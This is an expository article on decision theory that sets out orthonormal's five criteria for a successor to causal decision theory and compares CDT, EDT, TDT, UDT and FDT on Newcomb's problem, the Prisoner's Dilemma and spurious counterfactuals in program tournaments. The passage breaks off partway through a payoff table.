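# Criteria for a decision theory that improves on causal decision theory

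## Causal decision theory and the five criteria for replacing it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. A decision theory is a particular rule for choosing, and two such rules have dominated the academic debate since the late 1970s. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act with the highest expected utility, conditional on choosing that act. The two rules usually select the same act, but they give different results in a family of puzzles where an act is evidence of something it does not cause. In some of these puzzles, agents that follow CDT predictably end up poorer than agents that choose differently.

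That result has prompted a search for a third kind of theory, partly outside university philosophy departments. *Decision Theories* (orthonormal, 2012), written under a pseudonym for the rationality discussion site LessWrong, lists five features that a replacement for CDT ought to have. The list is informal and written for newcomers, but it is specific enough to test a proposed theory against.

### Expected utility, dominance and equilibrium

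A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. The scale works so that an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth exactly as much to the agent as a sure 5. The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* builds on a formula of this shape:

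EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is the act, and the sum runs over possible states of the world S, exactly one of which is true. Under both CDT and EDT, the agent should maximize this sum, but the two theories differ in how they interpret P(S if A).

For a follower of EDT, it is the ordinary conditional probability of S given A, that is, how likely S is in light of the news that the agent has done A. Causal decision theorists think this goes wrong whenever act and state go together without the one causing the other. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it does nothing to the next toss. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of a conditional instead: "if I were to do A, S would obtain". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. Lewis's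 own version, from 1981, starts from hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present act, and weights each one by a probability that does not vary with the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

These versions can differ in unusual cases, but not in the cases that matter here. Yudkowsky (2010) explains the contrast without symbols in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a report for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The evidential agent does what it would be glad to hear it had done, and the causal agent does what it expects to have a good physical effect on the world.

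Some choices need no probabilities because one option dominates the other, meaning that it is better whatever the other party does or has done. Someone who would most like to visit the zoo with a friend, but would rather be there alone than at home, should go whether or not the friend does. A student would misuse this reasoning if he argued that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass an exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. The mistake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is safe only if the states, here passing and failing, do not depend on the choice, and causal decision theorists take the relevant dependence to be causal. According to Yudkowsky's statement of their principle, an agent who prefers A to B if X holds, and also if X does not hold, should prefer A to B, provided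 that the choice cannot causally affect X.

When an outcome depends on the choices of several agents, game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Many games have more than one equilibrium, so the concept does not fully settle what to do. For example, if two friends want to meet and can each go to either of two cafés, both going to the first is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second. The concept is most useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because an equilibrium strategy there protects a player against the worst the opponent can do.

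### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case against CDT, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In orthonormal's telling, an honest alien named Omega, which can accurately predict what an agent would do, offers the agent two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Omega made its prediction in advance and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

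| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, and in each column the lower row is better by $1,000, so two-boxing is dominant. The CDT calculation gives the same result. If p is the probability that the million is in the opaque box, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, for every value of p. An EDT agent instead conditions p on its choice. If Omega is right 90% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, and dollars are treated as utility, the agent should expect $900,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing (a 90% chance of $1,000 and a 10% chance of $1,001,000).

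If Omega predicts accurately, the CDT agent leaves with $1,000 and a one-boxer leaves with $1,000,000. Causal decision theorists accept those figures but reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The same pattern appears without a fanciful figure like Omega. Gibbard and Harper, and Lewis a year later, observed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike poses a Newcomb problem for each of them. In orthonormal's version, X and Y have different goals for a joint project. X might be a writer and Y an illustrator who have agreed on a compromise about how a scene should come across. Each can keep to the compromise (cooperate) or quietly break it (defect), and if both break it, the scene only confuses readers. The payoffs, with X's first, are as follows.

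| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| X defects | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

X gains 20 by defecting whatever Y does, getting 70 instead of 50 if Y cooperates and 30 instead of 10 if Y defects. The same holds for Y, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation. The payoffs already reflect everything each player cares about, including sympathy for the other player, so appealing to kindness does not solve the problem.

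Now suppose Y is a copy of X, with a different goal but the same way of deciding, and X knows this. The two will choose alike, so either both get 50 or both get 30. A CDT agent still defects. If q is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 10 + 40q to X and defecting is worth 30 + 40q. X treats q as fixed because nothing X does can affect the copy. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 30. This happens even if X can prove beforehand that the two decisions will match.

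Another agent, Z, cooperates with any agent that shares its decision theory and defects against everyone else. Z gets 50 against its own copy, whereas X gets 30 against its own, and Z makes the same move as X against all other opponents. The example of Z is meant only to show that an improvement on CDT is possible, not to describe an ideal agent.

According to orthonormal, both losses come from one assumption, that an agent's decision is independent of the simultaneous decisions of others. Good predictors and copies of the agent both break that independence. Readers of the primer raised two objections. Sniffnoy pointed out that neither CDT nor EDT contains any notion of "other agents", who are just features of the environment, and that the two theories already disagree in problems with a single agent. In response, orthonormal conceded that CDT is a class of theories whose members can treat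 other agents in different ways, which matters for the second criterion below. Another reader noted that independence does not follow from the ordinary idea that the past causes the future. Identical twins may well decide alike because both decisions depend on the same genes, with no influence running backwards in time. Here orthonormal conceded that independence is a separate assumption, and the main one.

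### The list

orthonormal gives several reasons to look for a better theory than CDT. Some people see such a theory as a natural base for building AI. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself, and that expected to meet problems like these, would turn itself into something better than a CDT agent, although the new version would take account only of decisions that others made after the change. People also cite CDT's bad choices as evidence that rational agents cannot cooperate, but this argument is weaker if rational agents need not follow CDT. The last reason, which orthonormal calls speculative, is that many moral rules might turn out to be the equilibrium behavior of agents who use a better decision theory to pursue their ordinary wants.

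The criteria themselves, close to their original wording, are these:

1. The theory should be "formalizable at least as well as CDT is".
2. Its answers should be "at least as good as CDT's answers". Above all, it has to get "the right answer in 1-player games" every time, and in two-player zero-sum games it should "find or exceed a Nash equilibrium", as long as the opponent is also willing and able to do so.
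3. It should outperform CDT on the Prisoner's Dilemma.
   - It should bring about mutual cooperation with some agents with which CDT ends in mutual defection.
   - It must not cooperate with a partner that defects.
   - "(Arguably) it should defect if its partner would cooperate regardless."
4. It should one-box on Newcomb's problem.
5. It should be "reasonably simple, and not include a bunch of ad-hoc rules". The aim is to handle the prediction of actions in general, and not only the known special cases.

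The second criterion requires the right answer in one-player games, whether or not CDT gives it. This differs slightly from requiring agreement with CDT except in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In practice the two standards coincided for orthonormal, who told Sniffnoy that they could not think of a one-player game that CDT gets wrong.

In zero-sum games the gap is wider. One CDT agent may look for a Nash equilibrium. Another may treat its opponent as an uncertain part of the environment, start from an uninformed guess about what the opponent will do, and play the best reply to that guess. The reply need not belong to any equilibrium. Such an agent follows CDT faithfully and can still fall short of the second criterion. (The clause about a willing and able opponent is presumably there because it takes two players to reach an equilibrium.)

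The third criterion's demand for mutual cooperation is modest, since "some agents" could mean only the agent's own copies, and Z already satisfies it. An agent gets 30 instead of 10 by refusing to cooperate with a defector, and 70 instead of 50 by defecting against a partner who would cooperate regardless. The author includes the word "arguably" to acknowledge that people dispute whether a better theory should take the extra 20. In the comments, however, the same author stated without qualification that agents following two of the favored new theories defect against an opponent that always cooperates.

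The fourth criterion assumes an answer to a question that still divides philosophers, so a convinced two-boxer has no reason to accept it as a test. The middle three criteria judge a theory by how well its followers do, an approach that Greene (2018) calls "success-first" in *Success-First Decision Theories*. The first and last criteria concern the theory's form, so a theory could do very well in every game and still fail them.

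### The candidates in 2012

Three theories seemed to orthonormal to meet the list:

- Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed: choose as if setting the output of one's decision computation, on which others' valid predictions also depend.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT), from Wei Dai: choose the policy that is best on average from the standpoint before any observation.
- Ambient decision theory (ADT), a relative of UDT: consider only those consequences of one's output that one can prove.

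In a comment on *Decision Theories*, Wei Dai wrote that agents using TDT, UDT or ADT all take themselves to be deciding a logical fact, which is that the program they consist of produces a certain output. The consequences of the decision are whatever follows logically from that fact. They can include what a copy does or what an accurate predictor has already predicted, although the agent causes neither. To work out what follows, a UDT agent uses what Wei Dai called a "math intuition module" to assign probabilities to possible logical consequences, while an ADT agent uses deduction. Nobody had specified the module, so it was fair to say only that UDT "seems" to meet the first criterion at least. Yudkowsky claimed that TDT one-boxes, achieves mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and gives the same answer as CDT in the one-agent puzzles that philosophers use against EDT.

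CDT fails the list because it two-boxes on Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy. EDT passes on Newcomb's problem, but critics object to how it handles the Smoking Lesion, a one-player puzzle in which a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Deciding to smoke suggests that the smoker has the lesion, but abstaining does not prevent cancer. On the usual reading, an EDT agent abstains anyway. orthonormal also considered EDT much harder to formalize than the newer theories, because its answers depend on which reference class the agent assigns itself to, and no one knew how to formalize that choice. Several readers defended EDT, arguing that an agent with enough evidence about how the lesion works would see that its decision makes no difference to the cancer, and would smoke.

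The primer called theories that meet all five conditions "advanced". Vladimir Nesov, who had worked on such theories, objected that decision theory of this kind was "way too infantile currently" for that word. The reply was that these theories needed some name, and on 17 March 2012, four days after the primer appeared, its author opened a separate thread to collect suggestions. Readers offered "logical", "reflexive", "strong", "improved" and "superrational", the last after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's term for reasoning that leads like-minded players to cooperate. One objection to "logical" was that a variant of TDT could do without any logical specification of decisions. One reader strongly favored "reflexive", but the primer's author rejected it because it describes how the theories work. The label was supposed to identify theories by whether they satisfy the conditions,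 most importantly that they outperform CDT, and how they work was secondary. On that understanding, TDT, UDT and ADT qualify only as long as they meet the conditions, and a theory built on entirely different lines could replace them.

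## Stating a decision theory formally

orthonormal's first criterion is that a replacement for CDT must be formalizable at least as well as CDT is. A theory meets this standard if a description of the problem is enough to fix the answer, so that two people who apply the theory to the same description cannot arrive at different acts. The other criteria depend on this one. If a theory leaves room for judgment, a defender can always read it in whichever way gives the welcome answer, and tests of its results mean little.

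The criterion does not require the calculation to be feasible in practice, which is a separate problem. One reader of the primer *Decision Theories* objected to its calling a decision theory an "algorithm", because the primer's own chess example would require searching the whole game tree. But according to the essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a major goal of the field is to work out how an agent with unlimited resources would compute its alternatives so that it always picks the best act.

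### CDT's formula and the graph it needs

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put CDT and its rivals into a common form. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

The sum runs over possible outcomes o, and x is everything the agent has observed. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would occur in a hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. Theories of this form value outcomes in the same way but differ in how an agent should construct the hypothetical scenario from its beliefs about the actual world.

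For CDT, they use the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph G has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects, and it accompanies a probability distribution P over the same variables. The formula is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

V is the utility the agent ends up with, E is expected value, and "argmax" selects the act with the highest expected utility. The do operator makes the formula causal. It sets the variable Act to a, recalculates every variable reachable by following arrows from Act, and leaves the rest unchanged. Ordinary conditioning would also revise the agent's beliefs about the causes of its act.

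In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition affects both its act and Omega's prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. No arrow runs from the act to the box, so do(Act = one-box) and do(Act = two-box) both leave the probability of a full box at its earlier value p. Two-boxing therefore has an expected payoff $1,000 higher for every p, and calculating this requires no judgment.

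That is true only once somebody has supplied P and G. If the graph had a strong enough causal link from the act to the box, the same formula would recommend one-boxing, so people who disagree about the right act can end up disagreeing about the graph instead. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* points out that many academic discussions of CDT take the counterfactual probabilities for granted. The version of CDT that sums over causal dependency hypotheses, as in *Egan and Agents*, also takes its set of hypotheses as given. CDT is still in a fairly strong position, because Pearl worked out in detail how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment. A rival that is formalizable "at least as well" should therefore have a formula that determines the answer for a given model and, ideally, an account of where the model comes from.

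### EDT and the choice of reference class

In the same notation, EDT's formula is

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

orthonormal judged that EDT is not easier to formalize than CDT, even though this formula has no graph and no do operator, because its probabilities depend on the reference class. This is the group of similar cases an agent uses to estimate a probability for a new case, and the estimate can change with the group. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, so that treated patients die more often than untreated ones even though the drug helps. An EDT doctor who takes all patients as the reference class will withhold the drug, while one who compares only equally ill patients will prescribe it, though both apply the formula correctly.

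orthonormal added that the explanation of why EDT one-boxes appears to have the same structure as the explanation of why it gives up smoking in the Smoking Lesion. In both cases the agent treats its act as a sign of some earlier condition that it hopes for or fears. A basic implementation of EDT would then go wrong in one problem or the other.

Defenders of EDT answer that the agent cannot choose its reference class freely. It should condition on everything it knows about itself, so if Z fully describes that knowledge, the relevant probability is P(o | a, Z). For a doctor who knows how ill the patient is, or why she herself feels inclined to prescribe, the misleading comparison is irrelevant. Critics reply that people pick out the relevant correlations by intuition, which a programmer cannot just install in a machine. They may be right, but CDT's formula also contains P, and intuition is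 no more help to a programmer who has to draw the graph G. The reference class problem therefore looks more like part of the general problem of forming sensible beliefs than a special defect of EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out another difficulty, which is that EDT's formula leaves open how to construct P when P has to include probabilities for the agent's own acts. If the agent is certain that it will not perform some act, the usual definition of conditional probability requires dividing by zero. They read EDT as ignoring any such act. An agent that starts out certain of either one-boxing or two-boxing then has to make that choice, regardless of anything else it knows about the world.

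Schwarz (2018), a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, rejects this reading in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Many theorists, from Kolmogorov onward, hold that probabilities conditional on a probability-zero event can be defined. Even if they were undefined, Schwarz sees no reason for EDT to favor the remaining act. The dispute matters beyond EDT because an agent that understands its own decision rule well enough may be able to foresee its choice. A similar problem arises when the agent is a computer program with access to its own code.

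### A tournament of programs

Eleven days after the primer, orthonormal began a more technical series, *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis*. The series replaces agents with computer programs, so a decision theory counts as formal if someone with a good automated theorem prover could write it as code.

In the story, a programmer submits a program, X, to a tournament with large prizes. X plays a series of one-off games against other programs. In each game, X and its opponent Y choose separately from a list of options, and the expected payoffs depend only on the two outputs. Each program can read the source code of its opponent and of the game, and can access its own source code through quining, a standard programming technique. Programs may randomize, but they cannot carry memories from one game to the next or rewrite themselves.

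Most opponents are entries from other programmers who want to win prizes. The organizers also include special programs to test how entries respond, such as one that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and one that plays the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The predictor fits the format if it receives a payoff for matching X's choice. Exact copies of X may also play. X cannot determine whether it is a copy or the original, and its programmer collects only the original's winnings. There are more than enough prizes for everyone, so the programmer gains nothing by making others lose and should aim for the highest average payoff per game.

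This setting removes problems that have little to do with decision theory, such as whether an agent's senses and memory are reliable. It also divides the world for X into itself, its opponent and the game, a division no agent is given in ordinary life. One reader objected that programs with access to each other's code are playing a larger, ill-defined game instead of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because how a player decides should lie outside the game. Players in the textbook version cannot inspect each other's reasoning, but Newcomb's problem already involves a predictor with that ability, and the tournament defines the ability exactly.

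A cautious programmer could have X play a Nash equilibrium strategy in every game. That would keep X from cooperating with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but X would also miss easy chances to exploit weak opponents. Against an opponent that always throws rock in Rock, Paper, Scissors, X should throw paper, but the equilibrium strategy picks each option a third of the time. To find such chances, X needs an inference module, a component that tries to prove facts about programs from their code.

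No inference module can deduce the output of every program. This follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and also from the halting problem, which shows that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop. In the classic example, the module fails when run on a modified version of itself, built so that any correct answer would lead to a contradiction. A similar problem could arise when two programs each try to deduce what the other will do. A well-written module therefore returns either a correct answer or "unknown".

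### How a proof can make a program choose badly

With these pieces in place, an obvious design for X is what orthonormal calls naive decision theory:

1. For each option, assume that X outputs it, and try to prove what X's payoff would then be.
2. If this works for every option, output the one with the highest payoff.
3. If it fails for any option, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

The worst possible result would seem to be an equilibrium payoff. But consider a game with no opponent at all, in which X gets $1 for outputting a and $10 for outputting b. The programmer wants X to prove "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1" and "if X outputs b, the payoff is $10", and then to output b. Unfortunately, X could just as consistently go through the following steps:

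1. Prove "X outputs a".
2. Prove "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1".
3. Prove "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0".
4. Output a, because $1 is more than $0.

The third step is valid, although it looks like a mistake. In formal logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if X does not output b, every statement of the form "if X outputs b, the payoff is n" is true, whatever the value of n. A statement of this kind that is true only because the agent does not perform the act is called a spurious counterfactual. X makes no logical error, even though it outputs a because it has proved the third statement, and that statement is true because X outputs a.

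X can only prove spurious counterfactuals about options it does not output, since the real payoff would contradict a spurious counterfactual about the option it does output. The order in which X searches for proofs can affect which option it outputs. If X had found the genuine statement about b first, it would have taken the $10.

orthonormal suspected that a rival who knew X's code could exploit this weakness by steering X toward a harmful proof. Nesov doubted it at first, because he could not see how an opponent would push a spurious proof ahead of the natural one. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, then showed that a deception of this general kind is possible. His argument is easiest to follow in the one-player game.

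Let S be the statement "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0". Suppose a malicious programmer builds an inference module that searches through all proofs until it finds a proof of S, and that X outputs a as soon as the module reports one. If S has a proof, the module will find it, X will output a, and S will be true because X does not output b. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the formal system can prove this implication itself. By Löb's theorem, S must then have a proof. The module finds it and X takes the $1, even though the module returned only true statements. Another reader, gRR, proved that malicious code in the game can deceive X in a similar way even if X's own module is good.

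Some simple patches do not solve the problem. A programmer might forbid X to deduce its own output, but X could still deduce a seemingly unrelated statement about numbers that encodes a fact about its output, and no program can recognize every such encoding. The programmer also cannot safely assume that the genuine statements are simpler and so will be found first, as the results from Slepnev and gRR show.

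A more promising patch is for X to prove what its opponent would output in response to each of its options, then look up the payoffs in a table. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, orthonormal found no way for an opponent to exploit this version. But X would need to get the table from a trusted source, because it could not safely deduce the payoffs from the game's code. X could also still two-box, or defect against its own copy, after finding a spurious counterfactual about what the other party would do.

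### Substitution and the CDT program

orthonormal's solution is to have X rely only on facts that do not depend on what X finally outputs. The code of the one-player game contains a place for X's output. If X writes a in that place and runs the calculation, the result is 1, and if it writes b, the result is 10. Neither result takes the form "if X outputs b, then ...". Each is a plain fact about the game and remains true whatever X goes on to do, so X's own choice cannot make it true in a misleading way. In a two-player game, X can substitute every pair of possible outputs and so recover the whole payoff table from the code.

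This technique leads to a program for CDT:

1. Work out the payoff table by substitution.
2. Try to deduce what Y will output, given that Y can read X's code.
3. If this succeeds, output the best reply to Y's output.
4. If it fails, play a default Nash equilibrium strategy.

The second step is somewhat circular, since Y's output may depend on Y's own deductions about X. This is harmless, because if X deduces Y's output by valid steps, Y will produce that output. When X compares its options, it changes its own output in the payoff calculation and keeps Y's output fixed. Similarly, the do operator changes the act on a causal graph and keeps everything the act does not cause fixed.

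The program does well in one-player and zero-sum games, and it always picks a dominant option when one exists. It therefore two-boxes on Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy. Given an inference module, this formalization of CDT is precise enough to run, but CDT alone does not determine every line of the code. If a game has several equilibria, the programmer has to choose the default. A variant of the program accepts the best reply only if it yields more than the default equilibrium would. In some games the variant can hold out for a better result than the original program would accept, but it may end up with nothing against an opponent that always makes the same move. Both programs are faithful to CDT. Doing "at least as well as CDT" is therefore a demanding standard, but it does not require a theory to settle every detail.

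### Acting against proofs about oneself

The discussion of *Decision Theories* produced another repair, which one reader attributed to Nesov and called "playing chicken with the inconsistency". X still tries to prove what would follow from each of its options, but if it ever proves that it will not output some option, it must output that option immediately.

In the one-player game, suppose that X proves the spurious statement "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0". From the game's code, it can also prove that the payoff would be $10. The two statements can both be true only if X does not output b, so X can now prove that it will not output b. Under the extra rule, it then outputs b, and it has proved something false. An inference module that proves only truths can never reach this point, which means that it never proves the spurious statement in the first place. The rule has its effect without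 ever coming into operation. (X does have to check for such proofs before it acts on a comparison of payoffs, or the spurious statement could do its damage first.)

The primer's brief description of ADT fits a device of this kind. It says ADT uses "a kind of diagonalization" to predict the effects of different decisions without letting the final decision distort the prediction.

Besides safety, the choice between the two repairs affects whether a program can use logical connections between X's output and Y's. Substitution, as the CDT program uses it, ignores any such connection. The chicken rule leaves these connections in place, so a program that uses it may still be able to prove that its copy will cooperate if it cooperates. orthonormal argued more generally that the decision theories under discussion differ in how they use their inference modules, not in how good those modules are.

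### FDT's formula

To do better than the CDT program, a theory has to specify which other facts change along with the agent's decision. For TDT, Yudkowsky extended causal graphs to include computations whose results the agent is uncertain about, and represented the agent as one of these computations. He and Nate Soares built on the same idea in functional decision theory (FDT), which they presented as a new theory in 2017.

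Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both of them compute it. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, although neither display causes the other. A coincidental match is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, a different color in Paris would not have changed the color in Tokyo. Causal dependence counts as a special case, since a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

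An FDT agent compares its options by imagining different outputs of its own decision function. In each hypothetical scenario, it changes whatever subjunctively depends on that output and holds everything else fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares first write this as

FDT*(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

The operator "true" takes a logical sentence and revises P to describe a scenario in which that sentence holds. With such an operator, an agent could calculate how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is unclear how to define the operator, and they turn to graphs instead:

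FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The graph G now has to represent logical and mathematical dependence as well as causation. Inside the do operator, FDT(P, G, x) names a variable in the agent's model, and on the left side of the definition it is the act that the agent selects. This self-reference is harmless because the agent can have a variable for its own output without yet knowing the variable's value, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

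This formula differs from CDT's in two respects. CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act, whereas FDT intervenes on the output of its decision procedure. CDT also conditions on what the agent has observed. FDT uses the observation only to select the variable on which to intervene, namely the output for that particular input. (Yudkowsky and Soares actually prefer a version that chooses among whole policies, meaning rules that assign an act to every possible observation, but this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.)

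In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the graph has arrows from the decision function to both the act and the prediction. Setting the function's output to one-boxing makes the probability of a full box 0.99, for an expected $990,000. Setting it to two-boxing makes that probability 0.01, for an expected $11,000, so FDT one-boxes.

Given P and G, this calculation is as mechanical as CDT's, but FDT is weaker on where G comes from. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has given an account of subjunctive dependence comparable to Pearl's account of causation, and that it is unclear whether his framework could accommodate it. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. By their account, then, FDT matches CDT on the first criterion if the criterion covers only the formula, but does not yet meet it if the criterion also covers the source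 of the model.

In the tournament, if Y is an exact copy of X, X can detect this by comparing their source code. But a predictor may compute the same function as X with completely different code, and no test can recognize every program equivalent to X, because no inference module can deduce what every program does.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

Even with a complete list of the systems that compute the agent's decision function, FDT would still need a way to reason about mathematical impossibilities. If FDT one-boxes on Newcomb's problem, it does so of logical necessity, just as 6288 and 1048 necessarily add up to 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to consider what would happen if FDT two-boxed, which is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles, and they don't agree on how to evaluate them. Yudkowsky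 and Soares describe this gap as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

One possible way around this problem is for an agent to compare different decision functions instead of different outputs of its own function. It would imagine using some function f in place of its actual function d, and then imitate whichever f gives the best result. Using a different function is not a mathematical impossibility. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the agent's act by working out what d will do. For the prediction to match the imagined act, the agent has to suppose that the predictor treats d as though it behaved like f, which again raises the question of what would happen if d had a different output.

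Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output, and people answer such questions in everyday life. These are reasons to think a method exists. The comparison with mathematicians is limited, however, because they do not know whether the conjecture is true, while an FDT agent has to evaluate two-boxing even when it is almost certain that it will one-box.

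Schwarz doubts that any suitable method is available. When mathematicians assume something false to refute it, for example that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows from the assumption, including contradictions. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they would have to accept that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. This is essentially the problem of spurious counterfactuals, though it doesn't involve computer programs.

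The graph version of FDT has an answer to this objection. The do operator changes only the variables that the graph places downstream, rather than deriving everything that follows from the new value. Substitution avoids reasoning from a false premise in much the same way. But the answer is only as good as the graph, so the question of where the graph comes from is still open.

Schwarz also questions whether the agent's revised beliefs would still obey the laws of probability. The agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic while it supposes that FDT gives a different output. But these elementary facts can logically entail that FDT does not give that output. The agent would then be certain of the facts and also certain that something they entail is false, which the laws of probability forbid. Leaving the arithmetic out of a small graph can hide this conflict but does not remove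 it.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce covers FDT as well as CDT. The theorem shows that any agent whose preferences and conditional beliefs satisfy certain axioms will maximize expected utility in the general form given earlier. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes beliefs that remain coherent under supposition. It also assumes that an act is certain to occur in the scenario used to evaluate it, which is false in some of the cases used to support FDT. For example, FDT recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer because agents who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. But in much of the scenario used to evaluate refusal, the agent is not blackmailed and so cannot refuse.

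Another of Schwarz's objections concerns how far the imagined change extends. Suppose FDT outputs B in one problem and B′ in another, and an agent facing the first problem imagines that FDT outputs A there. The theory needs to specify whether the agent should still assume that FDT outputs B′ in the second problem. If the agent drops that assumption, it might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other. The formula would settle the matter given a completed graph, but Yudkowsky and Soares give no general rule for drawing one. Two people could therefore describe the same situation, draw different graphs and reach different decisions, which the first criterion is meant to exclude.

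Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT involves impossible scenarios too, because a CDT agent has to imagine its physical act changing while the output of its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, arguing that someone who considers what would happen if they took one box is considering a scenario in which their decision function outputs one-boxing. According to Schwarz, the versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and the philosopher Brian Skyrms certainly do not require impossible suppositions, and Pearl's version probably does not either.

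This suggests a simpler basis for FDT. Schwarz asks why an agent could not suppose that it is the sort of agent that picks A when it faces this problem. That supposition is possible, since there could be agents who pick A, whether or not they follow FDT. The proposal seems to work if the predictor has studied the agent, because a different kind of agent would have led to a different prediction. It is less clear that it works for two agents who reason alike but have no causal connection, like calculators that humans and aliens built independently. If one of them had been a different kind of agent, the other might well have stayed the same. FDT covers this case by appealing to a function that both agents share, but that appeal also requires the agent to suppose something impossible.

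Readers who defended FDT in the comments on Schwarz's post focused on whether its recommendations are right. One of them quoted Soares's view that the point of writing an algorithm to compare actions is to make it contradictory for the algorithm to output a bad one. On that view, any deterministic agent that deliberates has to consider outputs it cannot give, so the difficulty is not unique to FDT. But none of these replies gave a rule for working out what would follow from such an output. In 2020, in response to another defense, Schwarz repeated that the theory in the paper was formally underdeveloped.

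## Getting single-agent and zero-sum problems right

CDT does badly in a small family of problems and well almost everywhere else, so a theory could easily win at Newcomb's problem but do worse than CDT on problems CDT already handles well. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person could beat both CDT and EDT on average by following one theory on some days and the other on the rest. A real replacement has to be a single rule that keeps what both theories get right. orthonormal's second criterion requires it to keep what CDT gets right, especially in one-player and zero-sum games.

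The criterion is easy to meet for most choices. Yudkowsky and Soares expect FDT to agree with both CDT and EDT whenever an act is correlated only with its effects. The difficult cases are the puzzles on which CDT and EDT disagree, and some of these involve no other agent.

### What the CDT program guarantees

The CDT program X in orthonormal's tournament tries to deduce the output of its opponent Y and make the best reply. If the deduction fails, X falls back on a default equilibrium strategy. A game is in effect a one-player game if Y produces the same output whatever X's code is. In such a game, X is guaranteed the best result available if it can deduce Y's output.

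In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives X the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. If X makes the best reply to Y's strategy, X gets at least the value on average, whatever that strategy is. X's equilibrium strategy also secures at least the value on average, whatever Y does. So X can expect the value or more whether or not its deduction succeeds.

In Matching Pennies, for example, players X and Y each show a penny. X wins Y's penny if the sides match and loses a penny to Y if they differ. The game's value is 0, and either player can secure this on average by tossing their coin. But if X deduces that Y shows heads 60% of the time, X will show heads every time and win an average of 0.2 pennies per game.

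Outside these two classes of game, orthonormal made the weaker claim that X should get at least the payoff of its worst Nash equilibrium if the opponent is also trying to maximize its own payoff. This is correct if Y's output is a best reply to X's. When X has deduced Y's output, each program is making its best reply to the other, so the result is a Nash equilibrium and cannot be worse for X than the worst one. When X plays its default strategy instead, Y gains nothing by departing from the default equilibrium.

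The guarantee of a minimum payoff can fail, however, if Y's programmer exploits how X responds to a fixed move. The following game is an example, with X's payoffs listed first.

| | Y plays left | Y plays right |
|---|---|---|
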